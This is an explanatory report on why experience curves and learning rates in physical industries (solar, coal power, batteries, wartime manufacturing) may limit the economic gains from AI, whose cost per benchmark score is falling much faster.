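# How physical-world learning rates limit the economic impact of rapidly improving AI

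## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is getting cheaper much faster than buildings, power plants, metals and machines. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much this will benefit the economy as a whole. AI lowers the cost of cognitive work, meaning work that consists entirely of processing information, such as design, planning, analysis and coordination. Most of what people buy also depends on the physical sectors, meaning mining, manufacturing, energy, construction, transport and other activities whose output requires moving or transforming matter. For example, AI can improve the plan for a copper mine, but the mine still has to dig up the rock. The question is how far cheap cognitive work can speed up the physical sectors, and what happens to total output if it speeds them up only a little.

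### How fast AI is getting cheaper

In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated how fast AI is getting cheaper. Its analysts tracked the lowest cost, at each date, of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models). *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) reports that this cost fell about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold a year. The article summarizes Roodman's longer analysis, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), which covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. One of these is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on it for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

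Physical technologies have become cheaper much more slowly. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, AI has been getting cheaper 18 times as fast as lithium batteries, and 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century up to 1973. If those multiples compare exponential rates, which is the natural reading, electricity got about 5 percent cheaper a year and batteries about 13 percent. Most physical goods get cheaper more slowly than batteries, by a few percent a year at best, and some do not get cheaper at all. At these rates, the cost of a given benchmark score halves in a little over three months, while the price of electricity took about 15 years to halve.

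The 13-fold figure is an average of rates that vary widely. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems but only 7- to 10-fold on games. The rate varies more with how long ago models first reached a given level of performance. The cost of that performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. The slower rate applies to a firm that wants to automate a routine task that models mastered two years ago.

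Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2025) reached a lower estimate by a different method in *The Price of Progress*. They counted the tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) that each model used on a benchmark, multiplied the count by the lowest available price, and estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time. Among the models that gave the best performance for the money, this cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They took their benchmark results from Epoch's public database, so the estimate is more independent in method than in data. They attribute about a 3-fold annual fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. However, they also found that the cost of running the best models of the day rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models are larger and reason at greater length.

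Both estimates track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, and few buyers choose exactly that option. Two studies of market prices find slower declines. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. At constant quality, list prices there fell 71 percent a year, almost entirely because new models offered more for the money; sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model. The average price buyers paid per token fell only 17 percent a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds an index from the posted prices of 86 providers and finds that the quality-adjusted price per token fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with no fall in the last six months.

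| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed benchmark score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, for models with the best performance for the money | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | List price per token at constant quality, one marketplace | 3.4-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant quality, many providers | 1.7-fold |
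| Zhang and colleagues | Average price paid per token | 1.2-fold |

These figures measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A price per token also leaves out how many tokens a job takes. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. But the data for that test covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, too few to check the 13-fold figure.

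The larger doubt is how well benchmark scores measure a model's usefulness. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that part of the rapid fall in cost may be an artifact. Developers often make cheap models by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, and such models tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability warrants. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model would make a good employee. A November 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group's running list of publications, describes a trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch's own staff. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its overall capabilities index.

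So the 13-fold figure is best read as the rate for well-defined problems with checkable answers. The cost of finished office work, including retries and human review, probably falls more slowly, but nobody has measured it well. Even so, every estimate of the decline that holds quality constant is far above the few percent a year typical of physical goods.

### Terms for the physical side

Many manufactured goods follow an experience curve, or Wright's law, in which unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. That percentage is the learning rate, which is unrelated to the setting of the same name in neural network training. If a pump has a learning rate of 20 percent and the thousandth unit costs $100, the two-thousandth will cost $80 and the four-thousandth $64. How fast the cost falls each year depends on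 how long each doubling takes. The pump gets about 11 percent cheaper a year if cumulative production doubles every two years, but only about 1 percent cheaper if it doubles every twenty. Epoch's 13-fold fall is per year, so it cannot be compared directly with a learning rate.

An input's cost share is the fraction of total spending that goes to it. Suppose a new factory costs $100 million, of which $20 million pays for design, planning and other cognitive work and $80 million for materials, machinery and labor on site. Cognitive work then has a cost share of 20 percent. If its price falls 13-fold and nothing else changes, the factory costs about $81.5 million. A second 13-fold fall brings the total to about $80.1 million. The second fall saves much less because, after the first, cognitive work makes up less than 2 percent of the factory's cost.

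That arithmetic assumes that the builder goes on using the same amounts of everything. In practice a builder who can get design for almost nothing will use more of it, perhaps to find a structure that needs less steel. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another in this way. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs for each one percent change in their relative price. Let the price of design halve relative to steel:

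- With σ = 2, builders use four times as much design per tonne of steel, and spending on design rises relative to steel.
- With σ = 1, they use twice as much, and the split of spending stays where it was.
- With σ = 0.5, they use only about 41 percent more, and design's share of spending shrinks.

A scarce input limits output, however plentiful the others are, only when σ is below one. If design and steel each start with half of spending and σ stays at 0.5, unlimited free design can at most double what builders get from a given amount of steel. Economists call a task or sector a weak link if it improves slowly, is hard to replace, and so limits total output.

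Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times, the number of years a quantity takes to double at a steady rate. The economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. At that rate, a quantity doubles every 35 years and grows about 20-fold in 150 years. In this debate, explosive growth means that world output grows by about 30 percent a year or more, which doubles it in 2.6 years or less. An economy that doubled every year would grow 20-fold in a little over four years.

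It also matters whether AI raises output once or raises the growth rate permanently. In an economy that grows 2 percent a year, AI might gradually raise output over ten years to 10 percent above what it would otherwise have been, after which growth returns to 2 percent. Or it might raise growth to 3 percent permanently. Growth is about 3 percent in both cases for the first ten years, so we cannot tell from a few years of high growth which change is under way. After fifty years, the one-time gain still leaves the economy 10 percent larger than it would have been without AI, while permanently faster growth leaves it 63 percent larger.

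### Three cases that people often confuse

"AI transforms the economy" can describe at least three situations, each with different physical limits. A solar farm will serve as the example.

Suppose that only cognitive work becomes cheap. AI chooses the site, draws up the plans, fills in the permit applications and schedules the deliveries at almost no cost. Human crews still drive the posts and bolt on the panels, and the number of crews is limited. The gain depends on cognitive work's share of the total cost and on the extent to which better planning can substitute for labor, steel and time.

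Now suppose that robots also do the physical work, such as installing the panels, mining the copper and running the panel factory. The limiting case is full automation, in which machines can do every physical and cognitive task in production. The number of human workers then no longer limits output, but the farm needs as much glass, metal and energy as before.

Full automation is far from present practice, more because of cost than ability. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings such as controlled environments, but are cost-competitive with people for just 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. The projection depends entirely on that assumption, and whether AI will change how fast the prices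 of physical products fall is part of the dispute.

In the remaining case, those rates change and physical technology itself improves faster. The panels yield more power per square meter, the robots cost less to make, and the smelter uses less fuel, all sooner than past trends would suggest. This could happen while human crews still work on the site, if AI research produced better designs and materials. It also might not happen even if the economy were fully automated, in which case the economy would produce growing numbers of the same kinds of machines we have today.

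In the AI industry, software and hardware improve at very different rates within one product. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing performance a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. The cost of a given amount of computing therefore falls by about a third each year, which is exceptionally fast for a manufactured good but far slower than the fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. The chips also need data centers, and one that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build.

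Forecasts often combine these cases. In the "rapid" scenario of the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for example, AI systems surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks, so the answers cannot show what respondents expect from cheap cognitive work alone. Much of the apparent disagreement about growth arises because people have different cases in mind, but they still disagree when everyone assumes that machines can do physical work.

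*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives one of the two main answers, that weak links will keep growth modest for decades. The other comes from researchers who calculate how fast machines could build more machines. They conclude that a fully automated economy could double in size about once a year.

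## How fast physical technologies have become cheaper

The American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed Wright's law in 1936, after studying the cost of building airplanes. Researchers have since found the same pattern in products as different as solar panels, memory chips and polystyrene, and many forecasts of what machines will cost rely on it. Under a simpler rule, cost falls by a constant percentage each year, however many units the industry makes. The two rules fit past data almost equally well, but their forecasts differ widely if AI lets factories expand much faster than they do now.

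### Two formulas for falling costs

Wright's law is

c(x) = c₀ · x^(−b)

where x is cumulative production, c(x) is the unit cost at that point, c₀ is the cost of the first unit, and b is the learning exponent. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20 percent means that b is about 0.32. Time does not appear in the formula. If the factories stand idle for five years, the cost stays where it was.

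The rival formula is a general form of Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a former head of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use his name for any steady exponential fall in cost:

c(t) = c(0) · e^(−mt)

Here t is time in years and m is the rate of decline. The formula does not include production, so the trend would be the same even if factories were idle.

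These look like very different theories. In 1979, however, Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, pointed out that they become the same theory if production grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, so that x(t) = x(0) · e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

c = c₀ · x(0)^(−b) · e^(−bgt)

The first two factors are constant, and their product is the initial cost. The rest of the expression declines exponentially at the rate bg. So m = bg, and both formulas fit the cost record of such an industry equally well.

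Booms and slumps in production help less than one might expect to separate the two, because cumulative production is a running total. Even a bad year adds to it, so its growth is smoother than that of production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) calculate in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that if production grows about 10 percent a year on average, the growth of cumulative production fluctuates less than a quarter as much from year to year as the growth of production itself.

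The relation m = bg also converts a learning rate into a yearly decline in cost. If a machine has a learning rate of 20 percent, b is about 0.32. If its annual and cumulative production both grow 30 percent a year, g is about 26 percent as a continuous rate. The machine therefore gets a little over 8 percent cheaper each year. At that pace, it would take about 30 years to match the 13-fold fall in cost that Epoch AI estimates for AI in one year.

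To get the same fall in a single year, cumulative production would have to double about 11.5 times, since 0.8^11.5 is about one-thirteenth. A manufacturer that had built 10,000 machines would have to build about 29 million more by the end of the year, a roughly 2,900-fold increase in cumulative production. Even an industry that doubled its cumulative production every year, which would be extraordinary for a large industry, would cut its costs by only 20 percent a year at this learning rate.

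### The record across dozens of technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the formulas by testing their forecasts. They assembled cost and production data for 62 technologies, each covering 10 to 39 years, and used a method called hindcasting. For each technology, they fitted a formula to the data available up to some past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next.

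They tried six formulas. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based only on annual production, in which lower costs come entirely from larger scale, did worse at short horizons. This suggests that past production matters as well as current scale, but the gap was small, so scale probably explains a good part of the effect. A formula that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

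Technologies also differ greatly in how fast their costs fall. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected inflation-adjusted costs for 66 technologies and found a statistically significant decline in 53. The other 13 included crude oil, gasoline, corn, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

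The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by about 57 percent a year, followed by hard disks, transistors and memory chips at 36 to 44 percent. The median fall across all 66 technologies was about 6 percent a year. No technology's cost fell anywhere near 13-fold a year; the cost of DNA sequencing fell a little over 2-fold. According to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), an earlier study by Benson and Magee found that performance also improved at varying rates, from 3 to 65 percent a year across 28 areas of technology.

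Six percent is probably too high for physical goods in general. Farmer and Lafond took whatever series they could find, and people tend to collect cost data on technologies that are improving. Many of their series are for industrial chemicals and come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they cover decades when the output of those chemicals was growing quickly. On the other hand, cost per unit doesn't reflect improvements in quality, so a television that has a better picture than its predecessor but costs the same counts as no progress.

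How long can one expect such trends to last? Farmer and Lafond tested this with more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each using only six years of past data. In their simplest model, the variance of the forecast error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m, in this formula only, is the number of yearly changes that the forecaster used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from mistakes in estimating the trend itself, and it dominates at long horizons. Six years of data give five yearly changes, so the expression equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. In practice errors grow somewhat faster, because an unusually good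 or bad year tends to carry over into the next.

With that correction, the model described the actual errors well at nearly every horizon. Trends sometimes break, but rarely enough that past rates remain a useful guide. Farmer and Lafond expected the price of solar modules to keep falling by about 10 percent a year, with about a 5 percent chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. They also found that fast-improving technologies are the least predictable. Beyond 11 years, progress was somewhat slower than forecast, though few of their series were long enough to test this.

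The uncertainty is still large in absolute terms. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar systems would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

### Learning rates and yearly declines

Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's and Moore's laws again, using 51 technologies and a better statistical model. Wright's law was again more accurate, but only slightly, and when one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction. For solar modules, the two forecasts were almost identical. If production keeps growing at its past rate, both imply that prices will fall about 11 percent a year.

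Their estimates also show how much the growth of production matters in practice. The table converts their figures for eight technologies into percentages.

| Technology | Learning rate | Yearly growth of cumulative production | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | 47% | 84% | 45% |
| Transistors | 44% | 79% | 39% |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 38% | 89% | 36% |
| Laser diodes | 17% | 128% | 25% |
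| Solar modules | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Geothermal electricity | 47% | 5% | 5% |
| Wind turbines | 5% | 43% | 4% |
| Primary aluminum | 13% | 10% | 2% |

Hard disks and geothermal electricity have the same learning rate, but disks got cheaper about nine times as fast because the disk industry grew much faster. Laser diodes got cheaper faster than solar modules despite having a lower learning rate. Wind turbine production grew quickly, but each doubling of cumulative production cut costs by only about 5 percent.

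The high figure for geothermal is somewhat uncertain. Few records go back to the first unit ever made, so Lafond and colleagues estimated how much each industry had produced before its data began. For slow-growing industries that estimate is large, which lowers the measured growth of cumulative production and raises the learning rate. The last column doesn't depend on this estimate, so it is more reliable.

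All these series end before 2017, and some end much earlier. Roodman and Bye's comparison of lithium batteries with AI implies that the batteries get about 13 percent cheaper each year, close to the rate for solar modules. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robots could build more robots, estimates that AI chips' computing performance per dollar doubles about every two years. This means the cost of a given amount of computing falls about 29 percent a year, a little slower than the roughly one-third a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. Either rate would put AI chips between laser diodes and memory chips in the table.

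Robots matter most for the later argument about automated economies, but the evidence on their costs is the weakest. Forethought found no trustworthy experience curve for them. The only estimate it lists, from the investment firm ARK Invest, is that costs halve with each doubling of production. That would be a learning rate of 50 percent, higher than for any technology in the table, but ARK did not publish the underlying data.

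Even if ARK is right, the recent growth in the number of robots would not have made them cheaper very quickly. The number of robots in the world last doubled over six years. If cumulative production doubled at the same pace, a 50 percent learning rate would cut costs by about 11 percent a year, and a 20 percent learning rate by less than 4 percent. A forecast of rapidly falling robot prices therefore has to assume much faster growth in production or an exceptional learning rate, and preferably both.

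The 20 percent in these examples is the classic figure from early studies of aircraft. It is a convenient default, but Lafond and colleagues think it became standard largely because of which products early researchers happened to study. Solar modules come close to it. Lafond and colleagues estimate 23 percent for them, and a review of earlier studies found an average of 20.2 percent.

Forecasters also have to decide whose production to count. A country installing its first solar farms this year can buy panels from manufacturers with decades of experience elsewhere. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares versions of Wright's law in which a country's costs depend only on its own installations with one in which average costs depend on the world total, and uses the global version for its forecasts. This matters for a company or country that hopes to use AI to get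 ahead, because if experience is shared worldwide, doubling its own output may add only a little to the total that drives costs down.

### Does more production make things cheaper?

So far this report has treated a learning rate as a correlation between production and cost. If AI and robots allowed an industry to grow three times as fast as before, its costs would fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate under Moore's law. Which forecast is right depends on whether production itself causes costs to fall.

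There are good reasons to doubt that production experience makes costs fall, or at least that it is the only cause. Cheaper goods sell in larger quantities, so falling costs can raise production too. Costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to how much of a product has been made, such as better materials from another industry. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee, who found large improvements in technologies for which there was little production experience.

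The economist William Nordhaus built a simple model of the problem. In it, costs fall partly through experience, with a true exponent b, and partly through outside progress at a steady rate a, which continues however much the industry produces. Demand grows at a rate d for reasons unrelated to price, and it also rises by ε percent for each 1 percent fall in price. If production grows exponentially, a researcher who simply compares costs with cumulative production will measure the exponent

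(a + bd) / (d + aε)

instead of b. The two are equal if there is no outside progress. Now suppose that experience has no effect at all, so b is zero, while outside progress cuts costs by 5 percent a year. Let demand grow 10 percent a year on its own, and let ε be 1. Production then grows 15 percent a year, and the measured exponent is 5/15, or one-third. This corresponds to a learning rate of 21 percent. The researcher would find an almost perfect example of Wright's law in an industry where nobody had learned anything from production.

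Economists normally deal with this by adding a time trend to their statistical model to capture the outside progress. But when production grows exponentially, the time trend and cumulative production rise together, so the model can't separate their effects on cost. A good test needs an industry whose production rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with cost.

American factories in the Second World War provide an imperfect test of whether producing more of something makes it cheaper. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) argues that the military bought what it needed on the battlefield, with little regard to price. A wartime review board wrote that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders rose steeply, leveled off and then fell, so production did not follow a smooth exponential path. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armored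 car, for example, peaked in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labor needed for each car kept falling. That would be expected if cumulative production matters more than the current scale of output, but steady technical progress that did not depend on production could also explain it.

To separate the two, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer compiled three datasets. The first has 152 monthly series of labor hours per unit, mostly for aircraft, with some for ships and Ford vehicles. The second gives the unit costs of 523 military products at one point early in the war and one point late in it. The third has indexes of contract prices for branches of the War Department, and their main estimate uses seven of these indexes. For each dataset, they estimated the effect of experience with and without a time trend to represent outside progress. The table gives the results,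 with their exponents converted into learning rates.

| Wartime data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the decline due to outside progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours per unit | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

In each case, experience has a smaller effect than the simple comparison implies. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) concludes, as did an earlier version of the study, that experience and outside progress contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

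The evidence is stronger for labor hours than for contract prices. When the researchers let each product have its own time trend, the result for labor hours held up, but the effect of experience on contract prices vanished. The margin of error for contract prices was still wide enough to include the original estimate. The split between experience and outside progress also depends on how much the researchers assumed factories had produced before the war. Under all the assumptions they considered plausible, outside progress accounted for at most about 70 percent of the decline.

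Labor hours are also an incomplete measure of cost. A shipyard that buys a new crane needs fewer workers per ship, but it has to pay for the crane. This may be one reason labor hours fell so much faster than total unit costs during the war, though the labor data also come mostly from aircraft, which improved unusually fast. The products in the middle row are more representative of military production, and they had a learning rate of 4 percent, far below the classic 20 percent.

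The Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the war, show how much this omission can matter. They had long been a textbook example of learning by doing, the idea that workers and managers get better at a job by repeating it. In a 1965 study, Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in labor hours per ship to such learning. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) reexamined records in the National Archives and added data on the yards' investment in equipment. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer summarize his results as showing that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated learning by doing and that most of the gain in labor productivity came from additional capital. Thompson also found that the yards had achieved part of the gain by building worse ships.

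Research spending could create the same confusion. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had no product-level data on it, so some of the cost reductions they attribute to experience may have come from research spending that grew along with production. They cite a study of the chemical industry by Sinclair and colleagues, in which costs followed production most closely for products with their own research projects on the manufacturing process. In that case more production does lead to lower costs, because a company that expects to sell more has a stronger reason to pay for research, but doubling production without the research might reduce costs only slightly.

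Wartime factories are an imperfect guide to the present because they mostly made large numbers of a fixed design, whereas a solar manufacturer changes its product every few years. The results also varied widely between products. At the extreme, the army's Quartermaster branch paid rising prices during the war for clothing and other common goods, which had been in large-scale production long before it. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer left that branch out of their main estimate.

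How fast costs fall in a rapidly growing economy depends on this split. In the earlier example, the machine's production grows 30 percent a year and its cost falls 8 percent a year. Suppose automation instead makes cumulative production double every year. If experience caused the whole original decline, the cost will fall 20 percent a year. If experience and outside progress each caused half, and outside progress continues at its old pace, it will fall about 14 percent a year. If production has no effect, it will keep falling 8 percent a year.

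## Why some physical technologies improve quickly and others do not

The calculations so far take the learning rate as given, but it varies from 47 percent for hard disks to 5 percent for wind turbines. Some rates are even negative, as with American nuclear plants, which became more expensive as utilities built more of them. Researchers have several explanations for slow or negative learning. Some products have parts that depend heavily on one another, some come in units so large that firms build only a few, some need a new design for every site, and some use raw materials that never get cheaper.

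What AI could change depends on whether slow progress comes from a shortage of cognitive work, a physical limit or a rule made by people. Cheap AI directly relieves only the shortage of cognitive work. It can help a builder comply with a safety code, for example, but the code still applies.

### Parts that depend on one another

An engineer can often improve a desk lamp by changing only the bulb, but changing an aircraft wing also affects the fuselage, landing gear and fuel tanks, and may make some of them more expensive. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues modeled this difference mathematically.

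In the model, changing any component affects the costs of d components, including itself. Engineers work by trial and error. They pick a component, draw new random costs for it and the others it affects, and keep the change only if the total cost of those components falls.

Suppose that a new cost is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, and that past improvements have already brought every component down to 0.1. If the components are independent, a new attempt succeeds one time in ten. If each change affects three components, the three new costs have to add up to less than 0.3, which happens about once in 220 attempts. Improvements become rarer as costs fall, and this happens much faster in a tightly connected design. In the long run

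cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If attempts rise in proportion to cumulative production, this is Wright's law with a learning exponent of 1/(γd).

| γd | Learning rate | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many |
| 10 | 7% | about 1,000 times as many |

The total number of components does not affect a product's long-run rate of improvement, so a product with thousands of independent parts can improve as fast as one with ten. When some parts have many more connections than others, the parts that improve most slowly come to make up most of the total cost, and the product improves in rare, large steps.

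The formula matches simulated designs well but is harder to apply to real products. An engineer can describe a car as a handful of systems or as thousands of parts, and the two descriptions give different values of d. The model is therefore better at explaining why learning rates differ than at predicting a particular rate.

In this model, progress is slow mainly because finding a good combination of changes takes more cognitive work than is available. AI could search far more combinations, as long as it can evaluate a design without building it. Otherwise, each attempt also takes materials and time.

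### Large units and custom sites

A gigawatt of nuclear capacity can be a single reactor, while a gigawatt of solar capacity takes 2.5 million panels of 400 watts each. The panel maker has many more chances to try something new, and a failed batch costs little. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared energy technologies of very different sizes and found that those with smaller units had higher learning rates. Unit size accounted for about a third of the variation in learning rates.

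Learning rates for power plants usually measure the fall in cost per doubling of capacity, so they mix the savings from building more units with the savings from building bigger ones. Wilson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with learning rates per doubling of the number of units. Unit size again accounted for about a third of the variation in learning rates.

That leaves two-thirds unexplained, and size may partly stand in for complexity. Wilson and colleagues also found that cheaper, smaller devices have far fewer component parts, so we can't tell from this comparison whether small units improve faster because firms make so many of them or because they are simpler. Nobody has found a small substitute for a steel mill, a cement works or a long-haul airliner, so their large size is close to a physical limit.

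According to a summary from IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) compares 12 low-carbon technologies and attributes the differences in how fast their costs fell to how complex their designs are and how much each installation has to be customized. Complex products are slow to refine because they are hard to simulate or test in a laboratory. When products are customized, a lesson from one site may not apply at the next.

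Researchers at ETH Zurich have since used unit size, complexity and customization to forecast the cost of fusion power, which has no commercial record to extrapolate from. IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost* reports that they expect the cost to fall more slowly than earlier projections assumed. Developments Today's *A new warning for fusion's future economics* gives historical learning rates of 20 percent for lithium-ion batteries, 12 percent for onshore wind and 2 percent for nuclear fission. The wind figure is more than twice the rate Lafond and colleagues found for wind turbines, so small differences between technologies deserve little weight.

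The evidence on complexity is also mixed. Malhotra and Schmidt themselves call for better ways to measure it. *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024) found that complicated steps in making lithium-ion batteries, such as cell assembly, tended to have higher learning rates than simple ones, such as making metal foil. Perhaps a complicated process leaves more to improve, and a factory that runs it every day can find the improvements. A firm that builds a complicated object once every few years doesn't have that opportunity.

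A shortage of cognitive work is only part of the reason customization slows improvement. AI can draw up a separate foundation plan for every site at little cost, but soil and local building rules still differ from site to site.

### Fuel and raw materials

Even a perfectly designed coal plant has to buy coal. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006. They split the cost of each kilowatt-hour into maintenance, capital and fuel, where

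fuel cost = (coal price + transport cost) / (energy content of coal × efficiency of the plant)

The total fell 90 percent between 1902 and 1970, and more than half of the decline came from higher efficiency. The earliest plants turned less than 3 percent of the energy in coal into electricity. The average plant had reached 32 to 34 percent by about 1960, and efficiency stayed there for half a century.

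Much of the plateau in the efficiency of American steam power plants is due to physical limits. The laws of thermodynamics cap the efficiency of a typical modern plant at about 46 percent, and unavoidable losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment reduce that by about 30 percent, which leaves 32 percent. Hotter steam would raise the cap, but it requires more expensive materials. European and Japanese plants kept improving, so the American plateau was partly an economic choice.

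Once efficiency stopped rising, fuel costs depended mostly on the price of coal, which has no long-term trend. McNerney and colleagues conjecture that this is typical of traded commodities, because if everyone could see that coal would get steadily cheaper, traders would bet on the decline until it was no longer predictable. The argument does not rule out an unforeseen fall, such as one caused by a new way of mining.

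A flat fuel price sets a floor under the total cost. Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40 percent of the cost of coal power. If the other costs have a learning rate of 20 percent, the first doubling of cumulative production cuts the total by 12 percent, the sixth by less than 7 percent and the eleventh by less than 3 percent. The total never falls below 40 percent of its starting value, however many plants the industry builds. Mineral prices set a similar floor for batteries, and *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* warns that an ordinary experience curve, which ignores this floor, may be too optimistic.

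Coal power became 57 percent more expensive between 1970 and 2006, and almost 90 percent of that increase came from the rising cost of building plants rather than from fuel. One reason was that new regulations required pollution controls. McNerney and colleagues also mention falling productivity in the construction industry.

### Solar modules

Silicon's share of the cost of a solar module fell from 37 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 2012, even as the total cost fell sharply. The price of silicon dropped by about four-fifths, and manufacturers learned to saw thinner wafers and waste less of the material. Without these changes, silicon could have set a similar floor on module costs.

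The cost of making a photovoltaic module fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, worked out how much each change in the modules and their manufacture contributed to this fall. They wrote the cost as an equation in variables such as efficiency, silicon use and factory size, and filled in the values for 1980, 2001 and 2012.

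Because the variables all changed at the same time, their separate effects on cost are hard to isolate. The paper estimates each effect by multiplying a representative cost for the period by the logarithm of the proportional change in that variable. Between 1980 and 2001, for example, the share of sunlight that a module converts to electricity rose from 8 to 13 percent. The representative cost for those years is about $12.30 per watt, and ln(13/8) is about 0.49, so higher efficiency accounts for about $6 of the $25 decline. The table gives the results for all the variables.

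| Change | Share of decline, 1980–2001 | Share of decline, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per wafer | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Fewer rejected products | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% |

Kavlak and colleagues then asked what kind of activity caused each change. They attribute 59 percent of the total decline to research and development, 22 percent to economies of scale and 7 percent to learning by doing. Most of the rest came from developments in other industries, such as cheap silicon left over from chipmaking.

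The figure for learning by doing depends on a narrow definition that covers only small improvements from routine production. In practice, Kavlak and colleagues attributed only the fall in rejects to learning by doing. They acknowledge that factory experience may also have helped make wafers thinner and larger, which would raise its share.

More production still mattered a lot, because growing sales paid for research and justified larger factories. If private companies did half the research, private research, scale and learning by doing together account for about 60 percent of the decline. The even split is an assumption based on how much the public and private sectors spent.

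Research here includes laboratory experiments and trial production lines as well as thinking, so its large share is only partly encouraging for anyone who expects AI to speed up physical technology. Economies of scale required much larger factories, with typical capacity growing from 1 megawatt a year to 1,000. Some past gains also can't be repeated. The share of products that pass inspection rose from 75 to 95 percent, so it can rise by at most another 5 points.

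Solar companies also relied on progress in other industries. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) identified 81 inventions and process changes since 1970 that made solar systems cheaper, most of which originated outside the solar sector, according to pv magazine. Semiconductors and electronics were especially important. An AI system that worked only on solar panels would miss many of these sources of improvement.

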